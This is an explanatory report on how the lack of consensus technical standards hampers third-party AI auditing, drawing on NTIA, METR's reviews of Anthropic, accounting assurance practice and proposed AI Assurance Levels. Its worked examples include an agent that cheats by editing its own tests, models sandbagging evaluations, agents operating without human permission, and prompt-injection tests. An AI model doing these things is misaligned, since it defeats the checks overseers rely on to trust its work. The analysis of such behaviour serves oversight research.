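# Missing Technical Standards as a Barrier to Third-Party AI Assurance

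## What third-party AI assurance is, and the claim that missing standards hold it back

In third-party AI assurance, someone independent of an AI developer checks the developer's systems, or its claims about them, and reports how far others can rely on them. The practice borrows from older trades such as financial auditing and the testing of electrical goods, which work from rules settled in advance. AI assurance has few such rules. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the US Department of Commerce, called this shortage of technical standards a barrier to the work. It also held that developers' internal evaluations were ahead of independent ones, and that pressure to open up to outsiders could make companies examine themselves less rigorously.

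A May 2026 review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, illustrates what an assessor faces without standards. Anthropic had argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. METR (2026) examined that argument using some non-public material, and agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. For example, METR objected to the sample size, framing and coarse questions of a survey of model use inside Anthropic, and to a summary that counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on the report's evidence alone, but agreed because later evidence, including METR's own tests of the model, supported the conclusion.

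When METR judged whether Anthropic had passed, it had no agreed rule on how many people such a survey must reach, or on whether a sound conclusion with weak support counts as a success. It had to set its own criteria and explain them, and another reviewer could reasonably have chosen different ones.

Assessment procedures were just as unsettled. In February and March 2026, METR also ran a pilot assessment at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of whether AI agents inside these companies could start operating without human knowledge or permission. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR thanked company staff for their work on a process with "no established template". Any of the four companies could have left the pilot silently before approving the use of its non-public information. METR wanted future assessments to have clearer standards for what the assessor and the public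 can see.

### Evaluations, audits and certificates

In its first request for public comment on the subject, NTIA (2023) described assurance as giving external stakeholders reliable evidence that AI systems are legal, effective, ethical, safe and otherwise trustworthy. Accountants define assurance more narrowly. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022) is the Malaysian edition of an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial information. Under this standard, a practitioner gathers enough suitable evidence to express a conclusion about how something measures up against criteria, which are the benchmarks for the job. The conclusion must raise the confidence of people other than the party under examination. This definition excludes consulting, such as advising a developer on how to make a model safer.

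An evaluation tests or studies what an AI system can do, tends to do, or cannot do because of its safeguards. It produces a finding, for example that a model completed 30 out of 100 hacking exercises. An audit compares that finding with a stated requirement to determine whether 30 is too many. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary from the two main international standards organisations, includes a note to its definition of an audit that someone must define the requirements before the audit begins. On that strict reading, much of what people call AI auditing is evaluation or expert review.

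Certification is an independent body's statement that a product, process, person or organisation meets specified requirements. Accreditation is an accreditation body's statement that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) writes standards but does not issue certificates. It refers companies that want one to outside certification bodies.

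ISO/IEC also sort assessments by who carries them out. In a first-party assessment, the developer checks its own system. A second-party assessment is done by someone with a user's interest in the system, such as a purchaser. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no such interest. An outside consultant whom the developer controls still counts as first-party. Writers on AI often use "second-party" more loosely, to include contractors with a stake in the result.

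### Who does what in an assurance engagement

According to ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, assurance typically involves three parties. The responsible party, in AI usually the developer, answers for the thing being examined. The practitioner, or auditor, decides which procedures to carry out, gathers the evidence and writes the conclusion. The users, such as customers, investors or a regulator, rely on that conclusion. Either the responsible party or the users may hire the auditor, so being paid by the developer does not disqualify an auditor, but the auditor has to demonstrate independence in every case.

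The users of a report affect the audit even if they never speak to the auditor. When a company plans to publish the report on its website, nobody knows at the outset who will read it, and ICAEW's guidance is that auditors accept such work only if they can identify a typical user. Without one, the auditor may not know which criteria are suitable. Published reviews of AI models have this problem because a hospital that wants to buy a model and a legislator worried about catastrophes may read the same review, but they would need quite different thresholds.

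Engagements also differ in who does the measuring. In what accountants call an attestation engagement, someone other than the auditor, often the responsible party, does the measuring and the auditor checks the result. In a direct engagement, the auditor does the measuring. METR's review of the February Risk Report resembled an attestation engagement, since Anthropic had made the argument and METR examined it. The four-company pilot was closer to a direct engagement, since METR ran its own tests on models that the companies shared.

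Accountants also state how much confidence a conclusion should give. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then gives an opinion on the outcome. For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything they found suggests a material misstatement.

AI assurance has no shared scale like this, as two reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report illustrate. For their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto publication, though it made no redactions. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*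 (2026) followed in November, after what METR called a high-access assessment with extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. It helps that both sets of reviewers disclosed their access, but readers must still judge for themselves how much more confidence the November review deserves.

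### What makes a standard a consensus standard

ISO/IEC (2021) define a standard as a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognised body, that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. Circular A-119, the US Office of Management and Budget's policy on federal agencies' use of standards, defines consensus as "general agreement, but not necessarily unanimity" and sets out requirements for the process (OMB, 2016). Interested parties must have a meaningful chance to take part, and no single interest may dominate. Participants must have adequate notice, time to review drafts and access to each other's objections, and anyone with a procedural complaint must have access to an impartial appeal.

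A set of tests that one developer publishes is not a consensus standard, even if every competitor adopts it, and neither is an evaluator's in-house method. Either may still be good, and OMB lets agencies use other suitable standards where no suitable consensus standard exists. The consensus procedure gives people who did not help write the criteria a reason to accept them.

The verbs in a standard also matter. ISO/IEC reserve "shall" for requirements, which are objectively verifiable criteria that a company must meet without deviation to claim conformance. They use "should" for recommendations, which are courses of action that the drafters think particularly suitable without ruling out others. NTIA's example of a standard that makes recommendations is ISO/IEC 23894, a guide to AI risk management, under which top management "should consider" how to communicate its policies on AI risk. An auditor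 could hardly fail a company for not following that recommendation. Even a "shall" is legally binding only when a law or contract refers to the standard.

ISO/IEC rules also bar drafters from using subjective phrases such as "sufficiently strong" in requirements, and from specifying a product's reliability unless they know a test method that can verify it in a reasonably short time. A committee following these rules could not write that a model "shall be adequately safe". To write a more precise requirement, it would first need a test that its members trust. Some of the shortage of AI standards may therefore be due to a lack of measurement science, which more committee work would not fix.

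### NTIA's three claims

NTIA's report grew out of a request for comment issued on 13 April 2023, with 34 questions on how to hold companies accountable for AI risks and harms. NTIA (2023) had received roughly 1,447 written comments by mid-June. *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) attributes about 1,250 of them to individuals writing for themselves and about 175 to organisations or people writing in an institutional role. Industry and its trade associations made up about 48% of that smaller group, advocacy nonprofits 37%, and academic and other research organisations 15%. NTIA also met interested parties and drew on published research. The record behind the report consists largely of informed opinion and includes no measurement of quality across a sample of AI audits.

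NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024) describes the "current dearth of consensus technical standards" for evaluating AI systems as a barrier to assurance. It adds that the barrier "may be especially pronounced" for foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other companies adapt to many uses. Without such standards, companies that want to comply do not know what compliance requires, and audits give customers, government and the public less assurance. Commenters wanted standards for many things, including acceptable risk, model performance, data quality, security and internal reporting lines. A companion chapter, NTIA's *Standardize Evaluations As Appropriate* (2024), adds that more research is needed to develop evaluation methods that others can compare and replicate.

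NTIA did not think standards would be enough. Standards bodies hesitate to settle disputes about policy and values, and a standard can specify how to measure a risk without setting the level at which it becomes unacceptable. Complying with such a standard would not show that a company had managed its risks acceptably, so NTIA looked to law and regulation to supply the missing norms. A consensus standard might have specified how to run the survey in Anthropic's February report, but it might well have left open how low a risk must be to be called "very low".

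NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024) described internal evaluations as "more mature and robust currently" than independent ones, citing comments from trade associations and one software company. Developers have an advantage because they already hold the relevant material. NTIA still considered self-assessment unlikely to be enough. Companies may judge themselves more leniently than an outsider would, and other fields have found independent checks necessary.

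NTIA makes the claim about candour in half a sentence of the same chapter, while arguing for independent evaluation. It wrote that pressure on firms to open themselves to external scrutiny "may well be counter-productive ...". The worry is that staff who expect publication will look less hard for problems, so the claim concerns only the effect on a company's internal reviews.

NTIA's *Recommendations* (2024) groups the agency's eight recommendations under guidance, support and regulatory requirements. On guidance, NTIA said federal agencies should work with stakeholders on guidelines for audits and auditors, on standard disclosures about AI systems, and on how liability rules apply to AI. On support, it said they should invest in evaluation staff, tools, computing infrastructure and international standards work, and in research on testing. On regulatory requirements, it said they should require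 independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed, build the government's capacity to deal with AI across sectors, and demand sound assurance practices from federal suppliers and grantees.

In its recommendation on mandatory evaluation, NTIA acknowledged that requiring audits of all high-risk systems might not yet be feasible because the AI auditing industry was immature, and that some requirements might have to wait. But it also recognized that requirements would help the industry mature. Audits were already under way while committees were still writing the standards, so NTIA wanted auditors without consensus standards to "show their work" by disclosing their methods and their criteria for independence. According to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability*, NTIA's administrator, Alan Davidson, compared the proposed system to the financial audits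 of public companies and said it could take years to build.

NTIA's claims describe early 2024 and are based on comments written mostly in spring 2023. Outside evaluators have since worked with unreleased models and confidential company data, as METR did in 2026. It is therefore unclear how far each claim holds in December 2026: that a lack of consensus standards holds auditors back, that developers' internal evaluations are ahead of independent ones, and that outside scrutiny makes companies less frank with themselves.

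## What auditors use standards for, and what fails without them

In financial auditing, a standard-setter publishes guidelines and an independent, certified firm checks a business against them, as Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy explained in a comment to NTIA (CITP, 2023). AI auditors often have to do both jobs. CITP observed that people use the word "audit" for AI without much agreement on its meaning, and suggested that NTIA support a standard-setting organisation to work out what an AI audit is for.

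An auditor settles the scope, chooses criteria, gathers evidence, reaches a conclusion and writes a report. Standards serve a different purpose at each of these five steps, so the problem a missing standard causes depends on the step.

### Scope

An audit's scope sets which systems, risks and parts of a company the auditor examines. A standard for scope would list what auditors must cover, unless they explain why they left it out. Without one, the auditor and the developer negotiate the scope, usually in a confidential contract, and the developer controls the access the auditor needs. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a narrow scope can let a company honour its commitments in form but not in substance.

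An audit with a narrow scope can mislead even if everything the auditor reports is true. An audit of a company's flagship product may miss a riskier internal model with broader permissions. The company may relax a filter or add a tool after testing ends. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat window may still enable harm when it runs as an agent that chains many actions together. The public interface may be secure while the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) sit on a poorly protected server, where a thief could take the model without its safeguards. Brundage and colleagues call these abstraction errors, because someone has mistaken a part for the whole. They propose that auditors mainly audit the company rather than the model.

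NTIA made its own list of what an audit should cover, which it did not consider exhaustive. Under that list, an auditor should ask whether the system works as claimed in its likely setting, whether the data is good enough, and whether the system has mitigated risks "to a sufficient degree" according to independent evaluators, suitable benchmarks or both. The auditor should also examine what the company documents and discloses, as well as its controls, including whether someone with real authority who did not build the system reviews it. The list helps set the scope of an audit, but the auditor still needs criteria for the hardest question, which is how much risk mitigation is sufficient.

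### Criteria

Criteria turn a finding into a judgement. Accountants working under ISAE 3000, the international assurance standard, may use only suitable criteria, and ICAEW gives five characteristics that make them so:

- **Relevance:** the criteria lead to conclusions that help the intended users make decisions.
- **Completeness:** the criteria leave out no relevant factor that could affect the conclusion.
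- **Reliability:** similarly qualified auditors would reach reasonably consistent results in similar circumstances.
- **Neutrality:** the criteria lead to conclusions free from bias.
- **Understandability:** the conclusions are clear and not open to significantly different interpretations.

Suppose a developer asks an auditor to confirm that "the model is safe". The claim is hardly relevant to a hospital that wants to know how often the model invents drug doses, since "safe" may refer to something else. It is incomplete because it does not specify which harms, model version, safeguards and kind of user it covers. It is unreliable because one auditor might test for help with weapons and another for bad medical advice. It is not neutral if the developer can choose the meaning of "safe" after seeing the results. Readers will also understand it in different ways. ICAEW rules out vague descriptions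 of expectations as criteria, so an auditor following its guidance could not accept "safe" as a criterion.

A better criterion would be that a named version of an agent, with its normal safeguards on, tampers with the checks on its work in no more than 5% of runs on a published set of coding tasks. If the criterion also defines tampering, it is understandable, and two auditors could apply it in much the same way. But it may still be irrelevant to the hospital, and it may be biased if the developer proposed 5% after measuring 4%.

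Even good criteria can differ. In ICAEW's example, one person might measure customer satisfaction by the number of complaints resolved to the customer's acknowledged satisfaction, and another by repeat purchases over three months. A company could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

An auditor without established criteria can develop some for the job, and ICAEW suggests considering whether to consult the developer and the users first. Assurance is therefore possible without standards, but it takes more work because auditors have to justify new criteria from scratch. They can presume that established criteria are suitable if those criteria are relevant to users and nothing suggests otherwise. Established standards may still need adapting. ICAEW does not regard ISO/IEC 27001, the widely used information security standard, as suitable on its own, and recommends converting it into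 control objectives specific to the company. Under ICAEW's test, a law is probably too vague to serve as the criteria if two materially different accounts of the same facts could both count as properly prepared under it.

Users must also have access to the criteria. This is awkward in AI because evaluators keep many test questions secret, to stop developers from training on them or, in biology, because the questions and answers are dangerous. A partial solution is to publish the threshold and the type of task but not the questions. Users then know what counted as a pass but have to trust the auditor that the questions were good.

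In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues found no universally accepted or sufficiently detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. They propose drawing criteria from regulations, international standards, industry practice and companies' own commitments, with experts filling the gaps.

### Evidence and the people who gather it

An auditor needs enough evidence of the right kind. A standard test method could specify the number of runs, the tools available to the model, how hard the evaluator tries to bring out its abilities, and what counts as success. Without one, two competent evaluators can get different results from the same model, and a reader who learns that an auditor "found no dangerous capability" cannot tell whether the model lacked the capability or the auditor did not try hard enough to find it.

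Brundage and colleagues say an auditor should check several things before trusting a result. The test should measure what it is supposed to measure, under conditions that resemble real use, and the tested system should match the one customers get. The model should not have been trained on the test questions, and it should not be underperforming on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. They also suggest preregistration, in which the auditor records the questions, measures and success criteria before seeing any results. This would prevent the 5% problem above, at least if the auditor has not already seen the 4%.

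However, they do not want to standardise every test. They would let auditors choose their measures and ways of testing, because today's methods are immature and because unstructured attempts to break a system can find problems that no checklist anticipated. They prefer standardising the process and keeping records detailed enough for another auditor to repeat the work. In the full NTIA report, Goodman similarly suggests common standards for elements that most audits share, plus modules for particular industries or for foundation models. This seems sensible for a technology used in both self-driving cars and exam scoring, but it would take a lot of coordination. Goodman also notes that trade secrets may make an evaluation hard to replicate even if its method is standard.

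The quality of the evidence depends on who gathers it, so accounting also has standards for auditors. ISAE 3000, from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, is premised on the team following a professional code of ethics and its firm having a quality-control system. Non-accountants can use the standard if they meet requirements at least as demanding. An AI evaluator may be excellent at testing models but have no such rules to follow. Buyers then have little basis for distinguishing a careful specialist from a firm that has never tested an advanced model, or for judging whether an auditor depends too heavily on a client to risk upsetting it.

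Some thresholds from finance may not transfer to AI auditing. Brundage and colleagues note that rules elsewhere often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an audit firm's annual fees. They suggest that AI might need a higher limit, though they do not name one, because there are so few frontier developers that a single client could easily exceed that share of a specialist auditor's fees. Goodman also warns that strict credentials could shrink an already small supply of evaluators.

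### One result, three conclusions

To see how much depends on criteria, suppose an evaluator runs an AI agent 1,000 times and it cheats in 40 runs (4%), for example by editing the tests meant to check its work. Of the 1,000 runs, 200 involve safety-relevant tasks, such as changing who has access to a system, and the agent cheats in four of those. Three auditors, A, B and C, all accept this evidence as accurate.

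Auditor A allows cheating in up to 5% of runs, and passes the agent. This may be good enough for a buyer whose staff will check the agent's code anyway. A buyer who wants the agent to manage user accounts learns nothing from the pass about the four cases that matter most. A regulator cannot tell from the pass whether the agent cheated in 4.9% of runs or 0.1%, and cannot treat it as proof of legal compliance unless the law sets the same limit.

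Auditor A's criterion also does not specify whether the 5% limit applies to the measured rate or to the highest rate that is plausible given the evidence. If the runs are independent, 40 cases in 1,000 give a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 5.4%. The agent passes if the limit applies to the measured rate, but fails if it applies to the top of that interval.

Auditor B allows no cheating in safety-relevant tasks, and fails the agent. The buyer with user accounts to manage has good reason to demand a fix or look elsewhere, but the buyer who only wants help with code may turn down a suitable product. A regulator can conclude that the agent cheated at least once in a task B considered safety-relevant, but not how often. A shorter list of safety-relevant tasks might have turned the fail into a pass. Even a pass would not have proved that the agent never cheats in such tasks, because 200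 clean runs are compatible with a true cheating rate of up to about 1.5%.

Auditor C reports 40 cases in 1,000 runs and gives no opinion. Accountants offer a similar service, called agreed-upon procedures, in which they carry out specified steps and report what they find. Under ISAE 3000, this is not assurance. A buyer with its own risk limit can compare C's figure with it, ideally using a breakdown by type of task, but a buyer without the expertise to set a limit cannot tell from the figure whether the risk is acceptable. A regulator could compare the figure with a legal limit or with results for other agents tested in the same way, but could not cite C's report as a judgment that the agent is acceptable.

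None of the auditors has made a mistake, and a developer would presumably hire A if it could choose among them. Brundage and colleagues expect such "opinion shopping" if standards are too loose. A common standard would remove the developer's choice, but its writers would still have to choose 5%, zero or some other limit. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an advocacy group, raised the same problem with bias audits in a comment quoted by NTIA. Before an auditor can call a system unbiased, someone has to decide how much its performance may vary by race or gender, which is both a technical and a value judgement.

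### Yes-or-no audits and multi-factor audits

A and B each carried out what NTIA calls a yes-or-no audit, in which the auditor asks whether a system meets a requirement. In a multi-factor audit, the auditor weighs several considerations and makes an overall judgement. In a human rights impact assessment, for example, the assessor considers how severe and how likely the harms are in a particular setting, and involves people the system may affect.

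ForHumanity, a nonprofit that provides AI audit services, wanted AI audits to be as close to yes-or-no as possible if auditors could be held liable for false assurance, as financial auditors can. An auditor accused of negligence can more easily defend a count checked against a written limit than a judgment that weighs several factors. But a yes-or-no audit needs a requirement to check against, and NTIA expected that auditors without consensus standards might have to weigh multiple factors instead.

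One way around this is to audit the developer's own claims. Goodman considers such audits better suited to yes-or-no findings, and notes that US consumer protection law already offers remedies for false claims. PwC, the accounting firm, proposed a version in which management states that it complies with a framework and an outside auditor checks the statement. However, the developer writes the claim. If it claimed that its agent cheats in fewer than 10% of runs, an auditor could truthfully confirm this, but buyers still wouldn't know whether 10% is tolerable. Goodman treats checking claims as the minimum an audit should be able to do.

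Yes-or-no findings are easier to act on than the results of broader investigations. CDT (2025) argues that assessment against a defined standard can be highly effective in getting a company to reduce a risk, by triggering compulsory repairs or keeping a product off the market. But broader investigations can show that the established approach is inadequate. A yes-or-no rule adopted too early could therefore lead to firm action based on the wrong measure.

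NTIA wants auditors to disclose their scope and method in both cases, but considers this especially important in a multi-factor audit. Readers can look up a published standard, but if the auditor devised the approach, they have only what the auditor tells them. Suppose a fourth auditor considers the 4% figure together with the company's monitoring, its past incidents and interviews with staff, and calls the risk acceptable. Another auditor might have less faith in the monitoring and disagree. If both explain their reasoning, a buyer can see that the dispute is about monitoring and investigate it. Without those explanations, the buyer has no way to choose between the two opinions. Goodman suggests that disclosure may be the most important check on quality, whether or not auditors have credentials, though it does not make the two audits comparable in the way that a shared standard would.

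### Reports, inconsistent audits and "social washing"

A reporting standard specifies what an audit report must tell readers. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents US public company auditors, told NTIA that a consistent format lets readers compare reports. It also said that an accountant's report sets out the criteria, the level of assurance, each party's responsibilities and any limitations. Brundage and colleagues would add the auditor's reasoning and recommendations, as well as anything left out of scope and why, for example because the company refused access.

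AI audit reports also need rules for when they expire. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies change their systems so often that a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each certificate to specify the model version, safety settings and form of deployment it covers, and to lapse when these change materially. But the field has not agreed on how large a change must be to require another review.

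Many of the comments NTIA received on standards were about what happens when reports lack this common basis. PwC objected to using the word "audit" without reference to generally accepted standards, because readers cannot tell how much work the auditor did, what it covered, how much assurance it provides or whether the auditor was qualified. BSA, a software trade association, expected the quality of audits to "vary significantly" because auditors would measure against different benchmarks. Salesforce thought that standard definitions and methods would make audits more consistent and increase confidence in them.

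Others worried about deliberate abuse. Open MIC, a nonprofit that works with shareholders of technology and media companies, warned that without mandatory standards companies have an incentive to "social wash" their AI assessments, giving investors the impression of responsible use without any meaningful effort. Global Partners Digital, a human rights organisation, feared that impact assessments without measurable standards would provide only an appearance of accountability. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term "audit-washing" in 2023 for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent a system's characteristics, performance or risks. A developer could use Auditor A's pass in this way by advertising it without mentioning the 5% limit.

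These comments are predictions and don't measure how often washing occurs. Some commenters also have an interest in the outcome, since accounting firms sell assurance and would benefit from rules resembling their own, and software companies may prefer one predictable test to many. But an accounting firm, a software trade association and groups critical of the industry all expected much the same problem, so the prediction is harder to dismiss as self-interest.

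Standards alone do not solve the problem. Some commenters thought audits could become rote checklists, and Brundage and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, under which people who must meet a target optimise for it and neglect its purpose. Enron and Wirecard collapsed in accounting scandals even though financial auditing had detailed standards. Brundage and colleagues link such failures to auditors' dependence on a few large clients. Standards for criteria and reports would have made it easier to notice that A and B disagree, but they cannot make an auditor willing to fail a client.

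### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusion. The levels depend on how long the auditor works, what the auditor can see, and how much the auditor takes on trust. Auditors at the lower levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. At the higher levels, they also try to rule out deliberate deception.

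| Level | Duration | Typical access | What auditors can detect | What they can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions through an interface; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Capabilities that need sophisticated testing; practice that differs from the documents; concealment |
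| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some model internals; training and testing logs; decision records; interviews across several departments | Negligence; selective reporting of good results; differences between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, training data and relevant staff; continuous monitoring | Most concealment; major undisclosed training runs | Compromised monitoring tools or hardware; collusion between several parties |
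| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

At AAL-1, a single organisation or small team examines one AI system. The auditor can switch some of its safety filters on and off, run private tests and try to break it, but accepts most of the company's statements without checking them. The auditor might typically conclude that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Readers would learn little from this about the company's other models. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that such work would not qualify as an audit under some standards in other fields. They count METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report on the risk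 of sabotage by its models among the first examples of AAL-1.

An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on direct evidence. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's evaluations, tests the system with all safeguards removed, looks for sandbagging, and checks that the model under examination is the one customers use. The auditor also compares what staff do with what the company's policies require. The auditor might conclude that they reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its own release rules for a particular product. The auditor still assumes that the sampled areas are representative and that the company is not actively lying. Auditors at this level would need accreditation and face stricter independence rules, including waiting periods for people moving between developers and audit firms.

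AAL-3 covers everything the company does. Several accredited auditors follow major training runs and releases as they happen, and account for the company's computing power to check that it has not trained a large model in secret. Someone other than the company pays them, and an oversight body receives their unredacted reports. When the stakes are very high, a very skeptical outsider might still not rely on the result, because the company could have tampered with the monitoring.

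AAL-4 is for readers who assume that the company will cheat if it can. Separate teams check the hardware, dismantle samples to look for tampering, make unannounced visits and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Brundage and colleagues borrow from arms control, and think such audits might one day help the United States and China verify each other's compliance with AI safety rules. Governments would probably have to take part.

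Rough guesses put the cost at $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, about $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the two highest levels. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 achievable immediately and expected AAL-2 to be ready by mid-2026 if there was investment in standard methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible at that time. With early and significant investment, they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but they called both dates uncertain.

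They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the most advanced companies, for example those that in the past year produced a system within three months of the state of the art. They call for companies at the forefront to pilot AAL-3 and AAL-4 audits, but do not otherwise say who should undergo them.

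The proposal draws on considerable expertise, as its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and the product-testing company UL Solutions. Some of them also stand to gain from more demand for audits, and listed authors may not agree with every claim. The proposal is not a consensus standard in the sense used by ISO/IEC or the US government.

Much of the scale also remains unspecified. Brundage and colleagues call the levels "preliminary sketches" and want further policy analysis to specify them more rigorously. Their summary describes "typical" access, which leaves borderline cases open to argument. Jurkovic and colleagues, for instance, saw non-public material for their October 2026 review, as an AAL-1 auditor would, but had none of the direct model access that AAL-1 normally includes. It is not obvious whether their review is at AAL-1 or below it.

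The levels do not supply criteria, either. An auditor could establish with very high confidence that an agent cheats in 4% of runs, and A and B would still disagree about whether it should pass. According to ICAEW, criteria that are unsuitable for limited assurance are just as unsuitable for reasonable assurance. The same should hold for the AALs, since more access and time cannot fix a claim as vague as "the model is safe". Brundage and colleagues leave open which safety standards a law should require auditors to apply, besides existing regulations and companies' own policies. One option they mention is for governments to set a risk limit for companies and for private bodies to work out how to meet it.

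## Why two evaluators can measure the same AI system and disagree

Auditors A, B and C accepted the same evidence but still disagreed. In practice, evaluators often disagree about the evidence too. In October and November 2024, the government AI safety institutes of the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same tests on the same model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes how far apart their results were despite weekly meetings between their experts.

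On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Singapore's institute first scored the model at 89.9% and the US institute scored it at 96.4%. They compared their code and transcripts, and traced the gap to how their software extracted the model's answers and how many tokens (word fragments) they let it write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the UK gave the model 73.3 out of 100, Singapore 77.5 and the US 82.7. These differences did not come from mistakes. The US team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer improving the model's instructions. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed in the US and failed in the UK and Singapore.

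The network, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has published two larger exercises. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on fraud, data leaks and hacking. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) found that the institutes leading each of the three exercises also ran the models, while Kenya, for example, contributed tasks and annotations. The institutes therefore did not all work independently, and the two later exercises are better evidence of how graders disagree than of how whole teams do.

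### What the test measures

A test has construct validity if it measures what people think it measures. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 articles on language model benchmarks, warns that a high score on a test that lacks construct validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

In the hacking part of the third joint exercise, institutes from the UK, the EU and Australia tested two open models on two benchmarks, Intercode and Cybench. The choice of benchmark affected success more than anything else the institutes varied. In one comparison, the stronger model solved about 68% of Intercode and 11% of Cybench, which contains professional-level problems. Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards once a model can solve half of "a recognised set of hacking tasks". This model would pass that threshold on Intercode but fall far short on Cybench, so evaluators using different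 benchmarks would disagree about whether the safeguards were required.

A safety score can also mix up how careful an agent is with how capable it is. In the tests on data leaks, an agent could fail a harmless task by exposing private data or by being unable to use its tools. About 30% of harmless tasks in English ended in this kind of technical failure. Some agents also resisted an attack by accident, because they mistook the attacker's hidden instruction for ordinary text and copied it. A more capable agent might therefore get a different safety score without being more or less careful.

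Some tests contain errors. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs and collects benchmarks, puts the error rate at 43% for the three lower tiers of the first version of FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems. It treats 57% as the highest possible score on those tiers, so a perfect model would fail if the pass mark were 60%.

### How hard the evaluator tries

Elicitation is what an evaluator does to bring out a model's abilities, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts and any extra training. The number of attempts alone can change the result. If a model solves a task in 10% of single attempts, it has about a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9^10). Under a rule that counts a capability as present when the success rate is above 50%, an evaluator who allows one attempt would report it as absent, and one who allows ten would report it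 as present. The single-attempt rate is more relevant to a customer who needs the first answer to be right, and the ten-attempt rate to an attacker who can keep trying.

An average score does not show how much extra attempts would help. A model that scores 10% on a benchmark might have a 10% chance of solving each task, so that ten attempts per task would raise its score to 65%, or it might always solve the same tenth of the tasks and never the rest, so that extra attempts would change nothing. In the third joint exercise, the institutes gave two models ten attempts at each of Intercode's 79 tasks. The first model solved 45 of the tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the second did so for 39.

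Evaluators also limit how many tokens an agent may use on a task. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular tested models with unusually high token limits. The models solved about 8% of the institute's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The institute warned that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which would reverse the verdict if the threshold were a success rate between 5% and 30%.

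UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* later estimated the length of hacking task that the best models could complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. The estimate was about 2 hours with a token budget of 2.5 million and 14 hours with 50 million. If a safety policy set its threshold at a full working day, the models would fall below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

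But it would be hard to set one correct token budget in a standard. In the third joint exercise, the two open models gained almost nothing from more than 1 million tokens. UK AISI also found that extra tokens did not help on HealthBench, a set of health questions, and suspects that they help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. The effects of other settings are just as hard to predict. Prompting made a large difference to the SQuAD scores in the 2024 pilot, but in the hacking tests, neither rewording the agents' prompts nor removing one of their tools had a significant effect.

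### The software and hardware around the model

An agent needs a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions and carries out its actions. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

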